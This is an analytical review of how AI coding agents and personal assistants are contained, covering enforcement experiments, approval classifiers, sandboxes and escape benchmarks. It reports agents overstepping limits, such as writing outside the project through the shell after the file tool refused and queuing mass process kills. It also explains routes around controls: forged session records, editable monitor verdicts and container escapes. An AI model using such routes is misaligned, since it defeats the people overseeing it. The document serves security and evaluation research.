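Documentation can show that a limit exists without showing what enforces it, so Li and colleagues ran thirteen experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, covering 25 of the 116 mechanisms. Each run began in a fresh container with no route to the internet. In some runs, a script replaced the model and issued the product's own tool calls, which shows what the harness permits regardless of what the model does. In others, a real model chose the actions, and the team repeated each of these tests five times. All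 three products used the same OpenAI model, gpt-6.1-sol, but they give it different instructions and tools, so it can behave differently in each.

They judged the results by inspecting the container, because what the software prints can be wrong. One tool printed "deleted" for a command the harness had refused.

Sixteen mechanisms behaved as the map predicted. Seven were more complicated than the documentation suggested. The last two changed from missing to degraded because every product had some way to name a running task and to label the sender of a message, but neither was dependable.

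Some checks apply to an agent's file and web tools but not to its shell. In bypass mode, Gemini CLI's file tool refused to write outside the project folder, but its shell could write there. When a real model was in control, it wrote the file outside the folder in all five runs, four times after the file tool had refused. The page-fetching tools in Claude Code and Gemini CLI checked the address before connecting, but in all three products the shell reached an internal machine.

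A shell does not defeat every limit. In the other two modes, Codex CLI's kernel sandbox and Claude Code's approval prompt both held. An appendix to the paper claims that none of the three products' file checks applies once the agent uses a shell command, but the reported results support that only for bypass mode, where the user has chosen to turn off most of the protection.

**What sub-agents inherit.** A sub-agent is an agent that another agent, its parent, starts to handle part of a task. In all 45 runs, across the nine combinations of product and mode, a sub-agent could write outside the project exactly when its parent could. An agent that delegates a small job, such as checking spelling in one file, therefore gives the sub-agent all of its own file access.

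Claude Code's tool for stopping a background task reported success and removed the task from its list, but the program kept running. Gemini CLI could list background programs but had no tool to stop them. Codex CLI stopped the correct program. Users can still find and end a program through the operating system, but they have no reason to look for one that the tool has reported as stopped.

In bypass mode, Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite the saved records of their own sessions. Gemini CLI blocked the command, but only because a filter meant for something else caught it. When a user resumes a session, the harness loads the record without checking where its contents came from. All three products accepted a forged entry as a message from the user in all eight runs per product. The file that a person would consult after an accident can therefore also introduce false instructions into the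 next session.

Text that an agent writes into its memory file also comes back as an instruction in the next session, and in every project if the note is in the user's general settings. Deleting the file leaves a copy of the text in the session record. Li and colleagues found that all three products could also write to their own settings files in bypass mode, and that Gemini CLI could do so in the mode that approves edits as well. They did not test whether the products would adopt the changes.

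Claude Code saves checkpoints that a user can return to after a mistake. According to the product documentation that Li and colleagues surveyed, these do not restore changes made through the shell or most edits by sub-agents. No product can run a series of steps so that either all of them take effect or none do.

Under every harness, a program could read the passwords and keys in the environment of another program run by the same user, as expected from the matching rule for accounts. The environment is the list of settings a program receives when it starts. When asked to read out such a secret, the same model did so in all five runs in Codex CLI and four of five in Claude Code, but masked the secret in every Gemini CLI run. No harness blocked anything.

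In other tests, too, the model's habits made up for a check that the harness lacked. Only Claude Code's file tool refuses to overwrite a change that somebody else has just made, yet the real model preserved that change in all 99 valid runs, either by rereading the file or by appending to it. A false date in a note had no effect in 30 runs because the model looked up the time, but when a tool returned a false time, the agent accepted it in all 15 runs. A user cannot assume that the next version of the model will have the same habits.

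Claude Code and Codex CLI can also have a second model approve actions. Li and colleagues cut off or garbled this monitor's replies in five ways, and the action stayed blocked every time, after one to three minutes of retries. When working normally, Codex CLI's monitor approved all 30 harmless actions and Claude Code's approved 14 of 15. The exception was an action on a harmless test file, which the monitor classed as irreversible destruction. The setup around the monitor is weaker, because the monitor reads text that the agent wrote and Codex CLI stores the verdict in a file that the agent can change. The team did not try to persuade a monitor to approve a harmful action, so how easily this could be done is unknown. Monitoring is also expensive, because Claude Code's monitor read between 30,000 and 180,000 tokens for each action.

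### How far the results reach

Five runs out of five is weak evidence. Li and colleagues point out that it is compatible with a true rate as low as 57%, so they report only that no exception occurred. They tested one model and particular versions of three products. All runs were "headless", meaning that the agent got its task at the start and worked with no person at the keyboard. Such runs can show what the harness enforces, but they reveal little about what happens when a programmer reads each prompt before approving it, or approves everything. The paper gives no success rates for attacks.

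The verdicts on 84 of the 116 mechanisms are based only on analysis of documentation and design, without experiments or published measurements. The team calculates that at least half of the 116 would still be missing if those verdicts changed as often as the tested ones did. This estimate is a rough guide at best, because the team chose which mechanisms to test and favoured the ones that documentation left in doubt.

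Li and colleagues' list of what to build first deserves some caution. It gives top priority to two problems, the inability to undo a series of steps and the lack of a log that the agent cannot write to. Reliable stopping is in the lowest of three groups. They say they ranked the problems by how many missing or mutated mechanisms each one covers, but in their own table the top two problems cover 12 and the three in the middle group cover 40. The ranking does not measure danger either, and someone who wants to keep control of the machine would surely move stopping up the list.

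### Which defences would count as a reference monitor?

Li and colleagues also graded existing defences by Anderson's three tests for a reference monitor.

| Defence | Checks every access | Resists tampering | Verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the model's instructions | No | No | No |
| Marking untrusted text as untrusted | No | No | No |
| Training the model to rank instructions or keep them apart from data | Partly | No | No |
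| Code that intercepts tool calls; limits on which tools the agent may use; tracking where data came from; monitors that predict violations | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Formal policies and rule languages enforced by code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A sandbox on the host | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first three rows fail because the rule shares the model's input with the data it is supposed to control. (Training does not quite fail every test. The paper's text gives it no credit on any of the three, but its table allows it a "partly" on the first.)

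The lower rows look too generous. In the experiments, code outside the model checked the file tool but missed the shell, so a "yes" in the first column holds only if every route passes through the check, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. The last column is also open to doubt, because Anderson wanted people to be able to test the whole mechanism, whereas Li and colleagues ask only whether someone can check the policy in advance. A sandbox that the Linux kernel enforces easily meets their standard, but the kernel is far too large to test as Anderson wanted.

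### Four personal assistants under attack

Pirch and colleagues left out coding agents, reasoning that the makers of these agents control the environment and the boundaries more tightly. That is probably true in comparison with an unsandboxed OpenClaw, though the experiments on Claude Code and Gemini CLI suggest that the gap is smaller than Pirch and colleagues assumed. OpenClaw had already accumulated more than 100 published vulnerabilities, five of them critical, within about five months of its release.

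The researchers tested the assistants OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw with sixteen attacks. The attacker had no direct access to the machine and could only send the assistant messages or get it to use a malicious skill. A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with programs, that extends what the assistant can do. The researchers ran each assistant in a virtual machine, reset it before every test, and monitored at the kernel level which files and connections the assistant actually used. They counted an attack as successful if it worked within three tries. They kept the recommended settings, except that they turned on Nanobot's sandbox, as its documentation advises.

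All sixteen attacks worked on OpenClaw, eleven worked on NemoClaw, and seven each worked on IronClaw and Nanobot. Pirch and colleagues attribute IronClaw's result to its emphasis on security and its smaller set of features, but four of the attacks did not apply to IronClaw, so seven of the twelve applicable attacks worked. On Nanobot, a small program with its sandbox switched on, seven of fifteen applicable attacks worked.

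Nanobot blocked every attack in the five tests of whether an attacker could get past the assistant to the host's files, the program's own code, its settings or its stored keys. IronClaw and NemoClaw each let one attack through, because of what Pirch and colleagues call minor mistakes. OpenClaw blocked none of them. All four assistants failed two other tests, revealing one user's data to another and sending unsolicited messages to strangers.

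NemoClaw's results support the main argument of *Ring-0 by Default*. Its container kept most attacks from reaching the host, but NemoClaw still failed eleven tests, nearly all involving things inside the container, such as other users' data, the assistant's memory and its logs. These are much of what the owner of a personal assistant cares about. Running the assistant in a container protects the laptop but does not stop the assistant from revealing one correspondent's secrets to another.

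The choice of model matters more than the paper's summary implies. The main tests used an open model from the Qwen family. When the team repeated them with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, successful attacks fell from sixteen to five on OpenClaw, but only from seven to six on IronClaw. Both attacks on OpenClaw's logs still worked. Pirch and colleagues conclude that the choice of model makes a negligible difference to a substantial part of the attacks, which fits the IronClaw results much better than the OpenClaw ones. They also did little to adapt the attacks to GPT-5.5, and expect a determined attacker would do better.

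## What limits an agent's access, and how strong are those limits?

A permission system determines what an agent can access and when it must stop and ask a person. How often it needs to ask depends on how much it can access. An agent confined to one folder without a network connection hardly needs to ask about anything, but if it has full access to someone's account, its safety depends on which questions it asks and how closely the user reads them.

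Least privilege would reduce the number of questions, but as Christodorescu and colleagues showed, nobody can list an agent's permissions before the user has said what she wants. Even then, different steps of the task can need different permissions. In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) describe a coding agent that installs third-party packages and then runs tests. The installation needs the network and a folder to write the packages to, but the tests should have neither. A policy fixed at the start has to cover both steps, so the tests run with access that only the installation needed.

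Developers combine several kinds of limit, which differ in what they stop and what they cost.

| Limit | What it stops | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | Unwanted actions, while the model follows them | Everything, if other text overrides them | Almost none |
| Approval prompts | Actions that a person notices and refuses | Actions that she approves out of habit | Time and attention |
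| Rules in individual tools | Misuse of that tool | The same action through a shell | Writing rules for every tool |
| Separate user account | Reading the user's private files, stopping her programs | Shared files, the network, kernel flaws | Sharing each folder the agent needs |
| Kernel-enforced rules on a process | Access to anything outside a list, even under the user's own account | Kernel flaws, harm within the list | Working out the list |
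| Container | Access to the host's files and processes | Flaws in the shared kernel, any folders and keys placed inside | Preparation and slower starts |
| Virtual machine | The same, with a kernel of its own | Hypervisor flaws, any folders and keys placed inside | More memory and preparation |
| Separate hardware | Reaching the user's machine through a local flaw | Whatever the network connects it to | A second computer |
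| Network isolation | Sending data out, attacking other machines | Damage inside, misuse of allowed connections | Tasks that need the internet |

### Instructions in the prompt

A user can tell an agent not to touch the live database, and a good model will usually comply. But language models have no rigorous way to separate instructions from data, as *Agentic AI and Security* (2025) explains, so they may treat anything they read as an instruction. The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber security agency, cautions testers in *Securing AI testing environments* against relying solely on prompts or on safeguards built into the model.

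The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) applies the same warning to the harness in interim advice published on 20 August 2026, which formal guidance will replace. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC told organisations not to rely only on the controls that come with a model or agent framework, which may be insufficient where the risk is higher.

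### How often people approve

An approval prompt lets the user block an action the model requests, but it protects them only if they read it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%.

Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, though they may have simply preferred another approach. The number of people who turn the prompts off is stronger evidence of carelessness. Anthropic found that 62% of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. By June 2026, about half of active users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt.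 Many of these rules allow any program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows everything.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor, who knew they were in a coding study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A classifier (a second model that reviews each action) blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands and let through only six that a person had refused.

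The company had an interest in the result because it was about to make this classifier the default. The testers also had none of their own work at stake, and a developer might read more carefully before approving a command in her employer's code. The fall in refusals as sessions went on is harder to explain away, and it matters most for an agent that may ask for approval hundreds of times a day.

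### Replacing the person with a classifier

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the classifier as a research preview in March. On 14 August the classifier replaced the permission prompt as the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise. In October Anthropic announced the same default for most Claude apps. OpenAI's Codex has a comparable mode called Auto-review.

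In auto mode, Claude can read and search files without a check. It can also edit files in the project folder, where version control lets the user review the changes. Shell commands, network requests and most other actions go to the classifier, which receives the user's messages and the proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and tool output from the classifier's input, so that neither the agent's arguments nor text from a hostile web page can cause it to approve an action.

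More than twenty default rules describe what the classifier should block. Several protect people's control of the machine, for example by forbidding the agent to disable logging, install a scheduled job or login key, or change its own permissions. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If no user is present, it ends the process instead.

The classifier has stopped serious mistakes. In one session at Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (groups of containers) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors, but the classifier flagged the commands before they ran.

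The classifier also misses some dangerous actions. When Anthropic tested it on 52 that Claude had attempted in real sessions, it let through 17%, or about nine. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user's request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who bypass permissions, but "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully. Later work on the classifier with Apollo Research, a safety company, cut its miss rate on a set of artificial attacks from 12% to 7%.

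Another outside test, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, is weak evidence that auto mode's classifier helps. Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injections ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks, so the classifier had almost nothing to stop. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are better evidence that a reviewing model helps. The success rate against it was 19% with full access and about 6% with Auto-review.

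Approval prompts are still useful for risky actions, but they work best when other limits keep them rare. If an agent needed approval for everything, its user would face the long series of prompts that Anthropic's testers stopped reading. NVIDIA recommends that users approve every instance of an action that would break the sandbox's rules, such as a new network connection, and says that approving it once for all later uses is not enough.

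### Tool rules and separate accounts

A rule inside a tool can make distinctions that file permissions cannot, such as letting a mail tool draft messages but not send them. But the rule covers only that tool. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, a model whose file tool had blocked a write used the shell instead. Tool rules are dependable only if the agent has no shell, or if something else restricts the shell in the same way.

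When an agent runs under a separate account, the kernel checks its access, but the agent can still use the network and read whatever is open to every account. Files and keys may also accumulate in the agent's account until it is as valuable as the user's own. NVIDIA advises operators to manage a sandbox's lifetime so that code and secrets don't build up there, and an account needs the same care. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC wants each agent to have its own identity and only the credentials its task requires, short-lived where possible.

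### Sandlock: kernel rules without administrator rights

Creating an account takes administrator rights, and so do many ways of setting up a container. Sandlock, an open-source Linux program that Wang and Zheng described in May 2026, needs neither an account nor a container. It works because Linux lets an ordinary process permanently give up access for itself and every program it later starts.

When an agent runs a command, Sandlock first copies its own process. The copy gives the kernel a list of the files it may read, the folders it may write to and the network ports it may use, along with the system calls it may not make. It then loads the command, which inherits these restrictions. The kernel applies them in addition to the account's permissions, so a command running under the student's account cannot open her saved keys unless they are on the list. The restrictions also cover signals,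 so a command inside Sandlock cannot stop a monitor outside it, even if both have the same user ID.

Some decisions depend on what the command does. For these, the kernel pauses the system call and passes it to a supervisor, a process outside the sandbox. When a command tries to connect to an address, for example, the supervisor copies the address, checks the copy and opens the connection itself. If it checked the original and let the kernel connect, another part of the program could change the address in memory before the kernel read it.

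The supervisor can also tighten the rules while a command runs. For example, it could cut off the network when the installation ends and the tests begin, so one policy doesn't have to cover both. Sandlock can hold back a command's file changes until someone accepts or discards them, so the user can undo a mistake that affected only her own disk.

Sandlock's developers, Wang and Zheng, report that it starts in about 6 milliseconds, compared with about 300 for Docker and 100 for Firecracker, a lightweight virtual machine. The difference matters because an agent may run dozens of short commands a minute, and people are likely to switch off a sandbox that slows them down.

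Sandlock's protection depends on a sound kernel. Wang and Zheng leave kernel flaws out of scope, a large exclusion given how much code a kernel contains. They concede that Linux's built-in resource controls protect better than theirs against a program that deliberately tries to exhaust memory. Sandlock does not run on kernels older than version 6.12, which lack some features it needs. Someone also has to write the policy, and a careless one can leave the student's keys readable.

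### Containers, virtual machines and separate hardware

A program in a container can reach only what the container's owner puts inside, so the owner does not have to list what it may reach on the host. A flaw in the kernel the container shares with the host can still let the program escape, so NVIDIA recommends virtualisation. Virtual machines have also failed to contain cyber-capable agents in 2026 tests, according to InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026).

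Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC warns an agent may discover weaknesses in the technical controls around it and escape. Accounts of the NCSC's advice differ on who needs a sandbox. Infosecurity Magazine mentions one for higher-risk deployments, while Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* says organisations should always run agents in a "robust sandbox". Both report that operators must be able to halt an agent immediately.

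An agent on a separate computer shares neither a kernel nor a hypervisor with the user's machine. If it takes over the kernel, it controls only that computer, which the owner can unplug and wipe. The second computer costs money, and files have to be moved between the machines. The separation also protects little if the second computer holds the same passwords and is on the same office network.

### Network isolation

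An agent behind any of these barriers can still have an open network connection, so the operator must restrict network access separately. After an incident in one of its cyber tests, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, said the model had not escaped its sandbox, because the testers had deliberately allowed internet access.

Cutting off network access completely is safest, but many agents could not work without it. A coding agent has to download packages, and if the model runs in a provider's data centre, the harness must contact it at every step. The NCSC's compromise, according to Infosecurity Magazine, is to deny connections by default where possible and permit the necessary ones through an allowlist or a proxy, a program that inspects requests before passing them on.

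Data can still leak through an allowed address, because the same service may also host something an attacker controls. Sandlock can check which pages of a site a program requests, as well as the address. To check encrypted traffic this way, Sandlock has to decrypt the requests, which requires the program to trust a certificate. Wang and Zheng leave decryption off by default.

Dividing a task into stages can also limit an agent's access. *Agentic AI and Security* warns against combining sensitive data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally, and recommends splitting work so that each part lacks at least one of the three. With Sandlock, a developer can give each stage its own restrictions. For example, one stage might summarise an untrusted document without network access, while another uses the network without seeing the document. The text passed between stages still needs care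 because it can carry a hidden instruction.

### OpenAI's isolation rules of August 2026

OpenAI tightened several of these limits after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. The company soon restored a restricted way to execute code, then decided case by case which work could resume.

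The rules OpenAI published on 18 August require stronger sandboxes for any workload that executes code from a model or another untrusted source. They also cover software that could be compromised by processing a model's output. OpenAI designed its new network controls on the sensible assumption that a sandbox will sometimes fail. The controls are meant to stop an attacker who takes over one workload or one supporting service from reaching the internet or other internal networks.

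OpenAI also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and cut back standing privileges, which are rights an account holds even when it is not using them. It is investing in automated tests in which its own models continuously attack the boundaries. The strictest safeguards apply to all cyber-related work and to Astra, a then-unreleased model that OpenAI thought might have critical cyber abilities.

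These changes delayed research. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards desired results, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. On 18 August its largest planned training run was still on hold, and a significant number of workloads were waiting to move to the new environments. The company wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. Isolation accounted for only part of the delay, since OpenAI also used the time to extend its monitoring and test how its models behaved. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the pause as the first time the company had halted parts of its development over safety. OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

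### Harm through permitted actions

A sandbox would not have stopped the agent from deleting PocketOS's database if it allowed connections to the hosting company, because the agent sent a valid request with a valid token. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is a general weakness of rules about system calls. The kernel can check whether a process may write to a file, but it cannot detect that the content came from a note an attacker planted in the agent's memory. An instruction hidden in a tool's reply is also well-formed data that breaks no rule. When one agent hands a task to another with wider permissions, the kernel detects only ordinary messages between programs.

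Their main example is a company where one agent reviews proposed code changes and another releases the approved ones. An attacker hides an instruction in a comment on a change. The first agent reads the comment and saves a misleading summary. The second agent later retrieves that summary, relies on it and releases malicious code. Reading comments, saving summaries and releasing code are all things these agents are supposed to do.

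Zou and colleagues propose routing every input and action through a layer between agents and the operating system. The layer would verify which agent is acting and who authorised it. It would also label incoming content by source, keep those labels when the agent stores the content in memory, and check that a tool's system calls match its permissions. In the example, the summary would keep the comment's "untrusted" label, and the layer could stop the second agent from acting on the summary.

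The paper's diagnosis is convincing, but its remedy is still mostly a design. Its listed contributions are an analysis of the problem, an architecture, a security analysis and a comparison with other systems, with no experiment. Ordinary code can track where a piece of text came from, but it is harder to judge whether an action is what the user wanted, and Anthropic's classifier made most of its examined mistakes on that question. Because labels spread, an agent that reads web pages all day will also soon have a memory in which nearly everything counts as untrusted, and its operator will have to block much of its work or approve exceptions.

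## Which abilities turn access into control?

The student's coding agent has permission to rewrite her start-up file and stop her programs, but a weak model with the same permissions could spend an hour without finding the right folder. Four abilities largely determine how much control an AI system can gain from its access: operating a computer through the screen and the shell, working for long periods without help, getting past isolation, and keeping copies of itself running. The first two let the system use the access it was given. Getting past isolation gives it access that nobody approved, and copies on other machines can keep running after people decide to switch the system off.

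### Operating a computer

Earlier tests of computer use consisted of chores that take a person about two minutes, and the best agents now complete more than 80% of them. *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan and colleagues, 2026) introduced 108 longer tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. One task is to file an expense claim. The agent has to read the rules in a PDF, collect receipts from an email account and a bank's website, find the employee's details in an old report, and fill in a clumsy web form. A new email may arrive halfway through and change what the claim should contain. *OSWorld 2.0* uses its own copies of 31 websites, so every agent meets the same conditions, and a simulated user answers the agent's questions.

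When the agent finishes, a program compares the state of the machine and the websites with a checklist that averages 27 items. Each task gets a score from 0 to 1, and there are two ways to combine these scores. *RSIAgent* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents that uses the benchmark, gives the formulas. For N tasks with scores s₁ to s_N:

- partial score = 100 × (s₁ + … + s_N) / N
- binary score = 100 × (number of tasks with a score of exactly 1) / N

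An agent that got 26 of 27 equally weighted items right on every task would have a partial score of 96% and a binary score of 0%. Real agents also show a wide gap, and the two scores can rank them differently:

| Agent | Binary score | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |

GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead of Opus 4.7 on partial score but finishes far fewer tasks. No formula converts one score into the other, so one agent's partial score cannot be compared with another agent's binary score.

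An employer would care mostly about the binary score, because a half-filed expense claim is useless. The partial score also matters for control of a machine, because an agent can still change the machine without finishing its task. Yuan and colleagues describe one agent that uploaded a project and leaked an access key with it. Another agent saw that the disk had about 398 megabytes left, downloaded 372 megabytes of audio anyway and ran out of space.

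OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 at about 40 minutes a task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The size of Astra's lead over the best result in the table depends on whether 72.6% is a partial or a binary score. If it is partial, the lead is about 18 points. If it is binary, the lead is 52 points, and agents went from finishing a fifth of these tasks to finishing most of them within months.

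Even two scores of the same kind may not be comparable. *RSIAgent* used an August version of the benchmark and only the 82 tasks that run offline. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) gave its agent a shell as well as the mouse and keyboard, whereas the official results mostly come from agents that act through the screen.

Direct shell access adds less than one might expect, because an agent that can control the screen can open a terminal. Yuan and colleagues found that terminal commands made up about a quarter of the actions they analysed, nearly as many as mouse clicks. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct requests to programs. This suggests that capable agents will use a more direct method than the graphical interface when they find one.

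The agents forgot conditions in the instructions, missed messages that arrived during the work, and guessed when they should have asked the user. Few of their mistakes came from clicking the wrong thing. They spent less than 7% of their effort on noticing and fixing their own errors.

### Working for long periods

Such mistakes add up over a long task. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 finished 20% to 24% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that take a person under 45 minutes. No model in that analysis finished any of the tasks that take more than 163 minutes. Taking and keeping control of a machine can also require many steps that depend on one another, so it matters how long an agent can work before an error ruins the attempt.

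METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures this with the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task at which it predicts that an agent will succeed half the time. The length is the time a human expert needs. METR pays skilled people to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed, then runs the agent six times on each task. It fits a curve that relates the probability of success, p, to the human time, t. In its simplest form the curve is

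p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b log t))

where a and b are numbers fitted to each agent's results. The probability falls as tasks get longer and reaches one half when a = b log t, so the 50% horizon is e^(a/b). An 80% horizon comes from the same curve and is shorter.

The name is misleading because a two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent can run unattended for two hours. An agent is typically several times faster than a person on tasks it completes. It also does not have an even chance of completing every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

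In 2026 METR had too few long tasks to measure the most capable models reliably. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of "at least 16 hours", with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. If a model still solves most of the longest tasks, the task length at which its success rate would fall to one half lies beyond the data, and small changes in the fitted curve move the estimate by many hours. In May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In June it could not give a robust figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, a problem that Metavert discusses under the heading of cheating. A developer that had promised new safeguards at a horizon of 40 hours could not have used these tasks to tell whether its model had reached that threshold.

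A steady doubling of the time horizon does not imply steady progress in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 26 AI systems' results on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

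In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn that these abilities are getting harder to measure. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models kept improving on tasks where a program can check the answer but remained weaker on those that call for judgment. When METR asked the models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

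Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such tests exaggerate what agents can do in real work. He cites OpenAI's data on its internal work, where the length of tasks that agents complete with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations from METR's chart predict. His objection is probably right for work that involves colleagues and unclear goals. It applies less to controlling an operating system, where a command usually works or returns an error and the agent can try again. But staying unnoticed for weeks on a machine that people use would require the kind of judgment that models are still bad at.

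### Getting past isolation

An agent confined to an empty sandbox has little to control unless it can escape, however good it is at long tasks. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) uses SandboxEscapeBench, a test from the University of Oxford and UK AISI, to measure this ability. Each task puts the model in a container inside a virtual machine. The virtual machine has a file containing a line of secret text that the model can't normally read from the container, and a run succeeds only if the model submits exactly that text. A model that escapes the container is still inside the virtual machine, so the researchers can observe escapes without exposing real systems.

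The test has 18 tasks, each containing a weakness that was already publicly documented. The weaknesses range from set-up mistakes that a specialist could exploit in less than ten minutes to flaws that would take one or two hours. One expert rated the tasks from 1 to 5 for difficulty. Two others rated them independently, and no two raters differed by more than two points on any task. Seven tasks are at level 3 and five are at levels 4 and 5.

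The model had a shell and, in most tasks, administrator rights inside the container. The researchers told it that it was in a container and should escape, but not which weakness was present. They ran each model five times on each task, for a total of 90 runs per model, with up to 2.5 million tokens per run.

GPT-5 succeeded in 50% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%. Both succeeded in 40% of runs at level 3 and in none at levels 4 and 5, so they got out in nearly every run at the two easiest levels. Two smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, succeeded in only 18% and 16% of runs, respectively.

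GPT-5.2 scored only 27%, although it is newer than GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have weakened its skills as an agent. Judging by their transcripts, a simpler explanation for at least part of the drop is that the model was often unwilling to do the task. It stopped trying in 92% of its failed runs, and nearly half of all its runs contained language that looked like a refusal, often a demand for proof of authorisation. A user who overcame this reluctance might therefore find the model more capable than its score indicates.

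Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved all 18 tasks at least once. It failed in 14 of its 90 runs. In all 14, the sandbox stopped responding after the model's attempt damaged it. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because in real use it would attract attention and leave the agent unable to act. That is reasonable for measuring successful escapes, but the crashes provide little evidence about what the model could have done if the sandbox had kept running.

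The paper gives two overall figures for Opus 4.5, 0.49 and 56%. The first is the share of its 90 runs that succeeded (44). The second appears in a comparison with Mythos Preview and is described as a share of "samples". It almost certainly refers to tasks, because ten of 18 is 56% and the figure for Mythos Preview counts tasks solved at least once. Opus 4.5 therefore succeeded in 49% of runs and Mythos Preview in 84%, and they solved 56% and 100% of tasks respectively. Neither comparison is quite fair to the older model, because Mythos Preview could use 100 million tokens per run, forty times as many as Opus 4.5.

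These figures do not measure how likely an agent is to escape in real use, because Marchand and colleagues planted the weaknesses and told the models to get out. Nobody was watching for intrusions either, so the models did not need to be discreet. A well-maintained container watched by a security team is harder to escape. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* accordingly says that models can escape sandboxes with common set-up mistakes when prompted to do so. The incidents of 2026 help to answer the separate question of whether models cross boundaries unprompted.

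In other respects the test may understate the danger. The harness was simple, and the models had no search tool. Opus 4.5 roughly doubled its success on the hard tasks when the researchers told it which weakness was present, though GPT-5 hardly benefited from the same hints. An agent that could look up known flaws might therefore do better too. The public tasks also leave out undiscovered flaws, which a very capable model might find.

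The planted mistakes are plausible, as AISI notes that they easily arise in developers' tools and hastily built prototypes. During development, models reached the secret text by four routes that the researchers had not intended, even though the researchers had set out to build a secure test. Escapes from the virtual machine were outside the scope of the test, so the results do not show how well a hypervisor contains a model.

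### What a larger computing budget changes

A model uses tokens as it reads, reasons and issues commands, so a token limit restricts how long it can keep trying. In SandboxEscapeBench, each tenfold increase in that limit raised the average success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Many runs cost only about a dollar, so almost anyone could afford a larger budget.

The same model can therefore fall above or below a threshold, depending on how many tokens and tries it gets. Suppose a regulator required stronger isolation for any model that escapes in at least half of its level 3 runs. GPT-5, at 40% with 2.5 million tokens, would fall below the threshold. With 25 million tokens it might fall above it, even with no retraining or change in permissions. Marchand and colleagues draw the same conclusion and add that retries and parallel attempts can also move a system across a threshold.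 The two figures for Opus 4.5 show the effect of retries, with a higher success rate when one success in five tries is enough. If a capability threshold doesn't specify the number of tokens and tries, a developer can choose numbers that give the result it wants.

More computing does not help every model equally. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 stayed at about 14% on the binary score whether it had 150, 300 or 500 steps. Opus 4.8 reached nearly 21%, but it produced about 225,000 tokens per task, six times as many as GPT-5.5, and cost about $72 per task. Success on the harder tasks also levelled off in the longer escape runs, but Marchand and colleagues consider this inconclusive because crashed sandboxes caused much of it.

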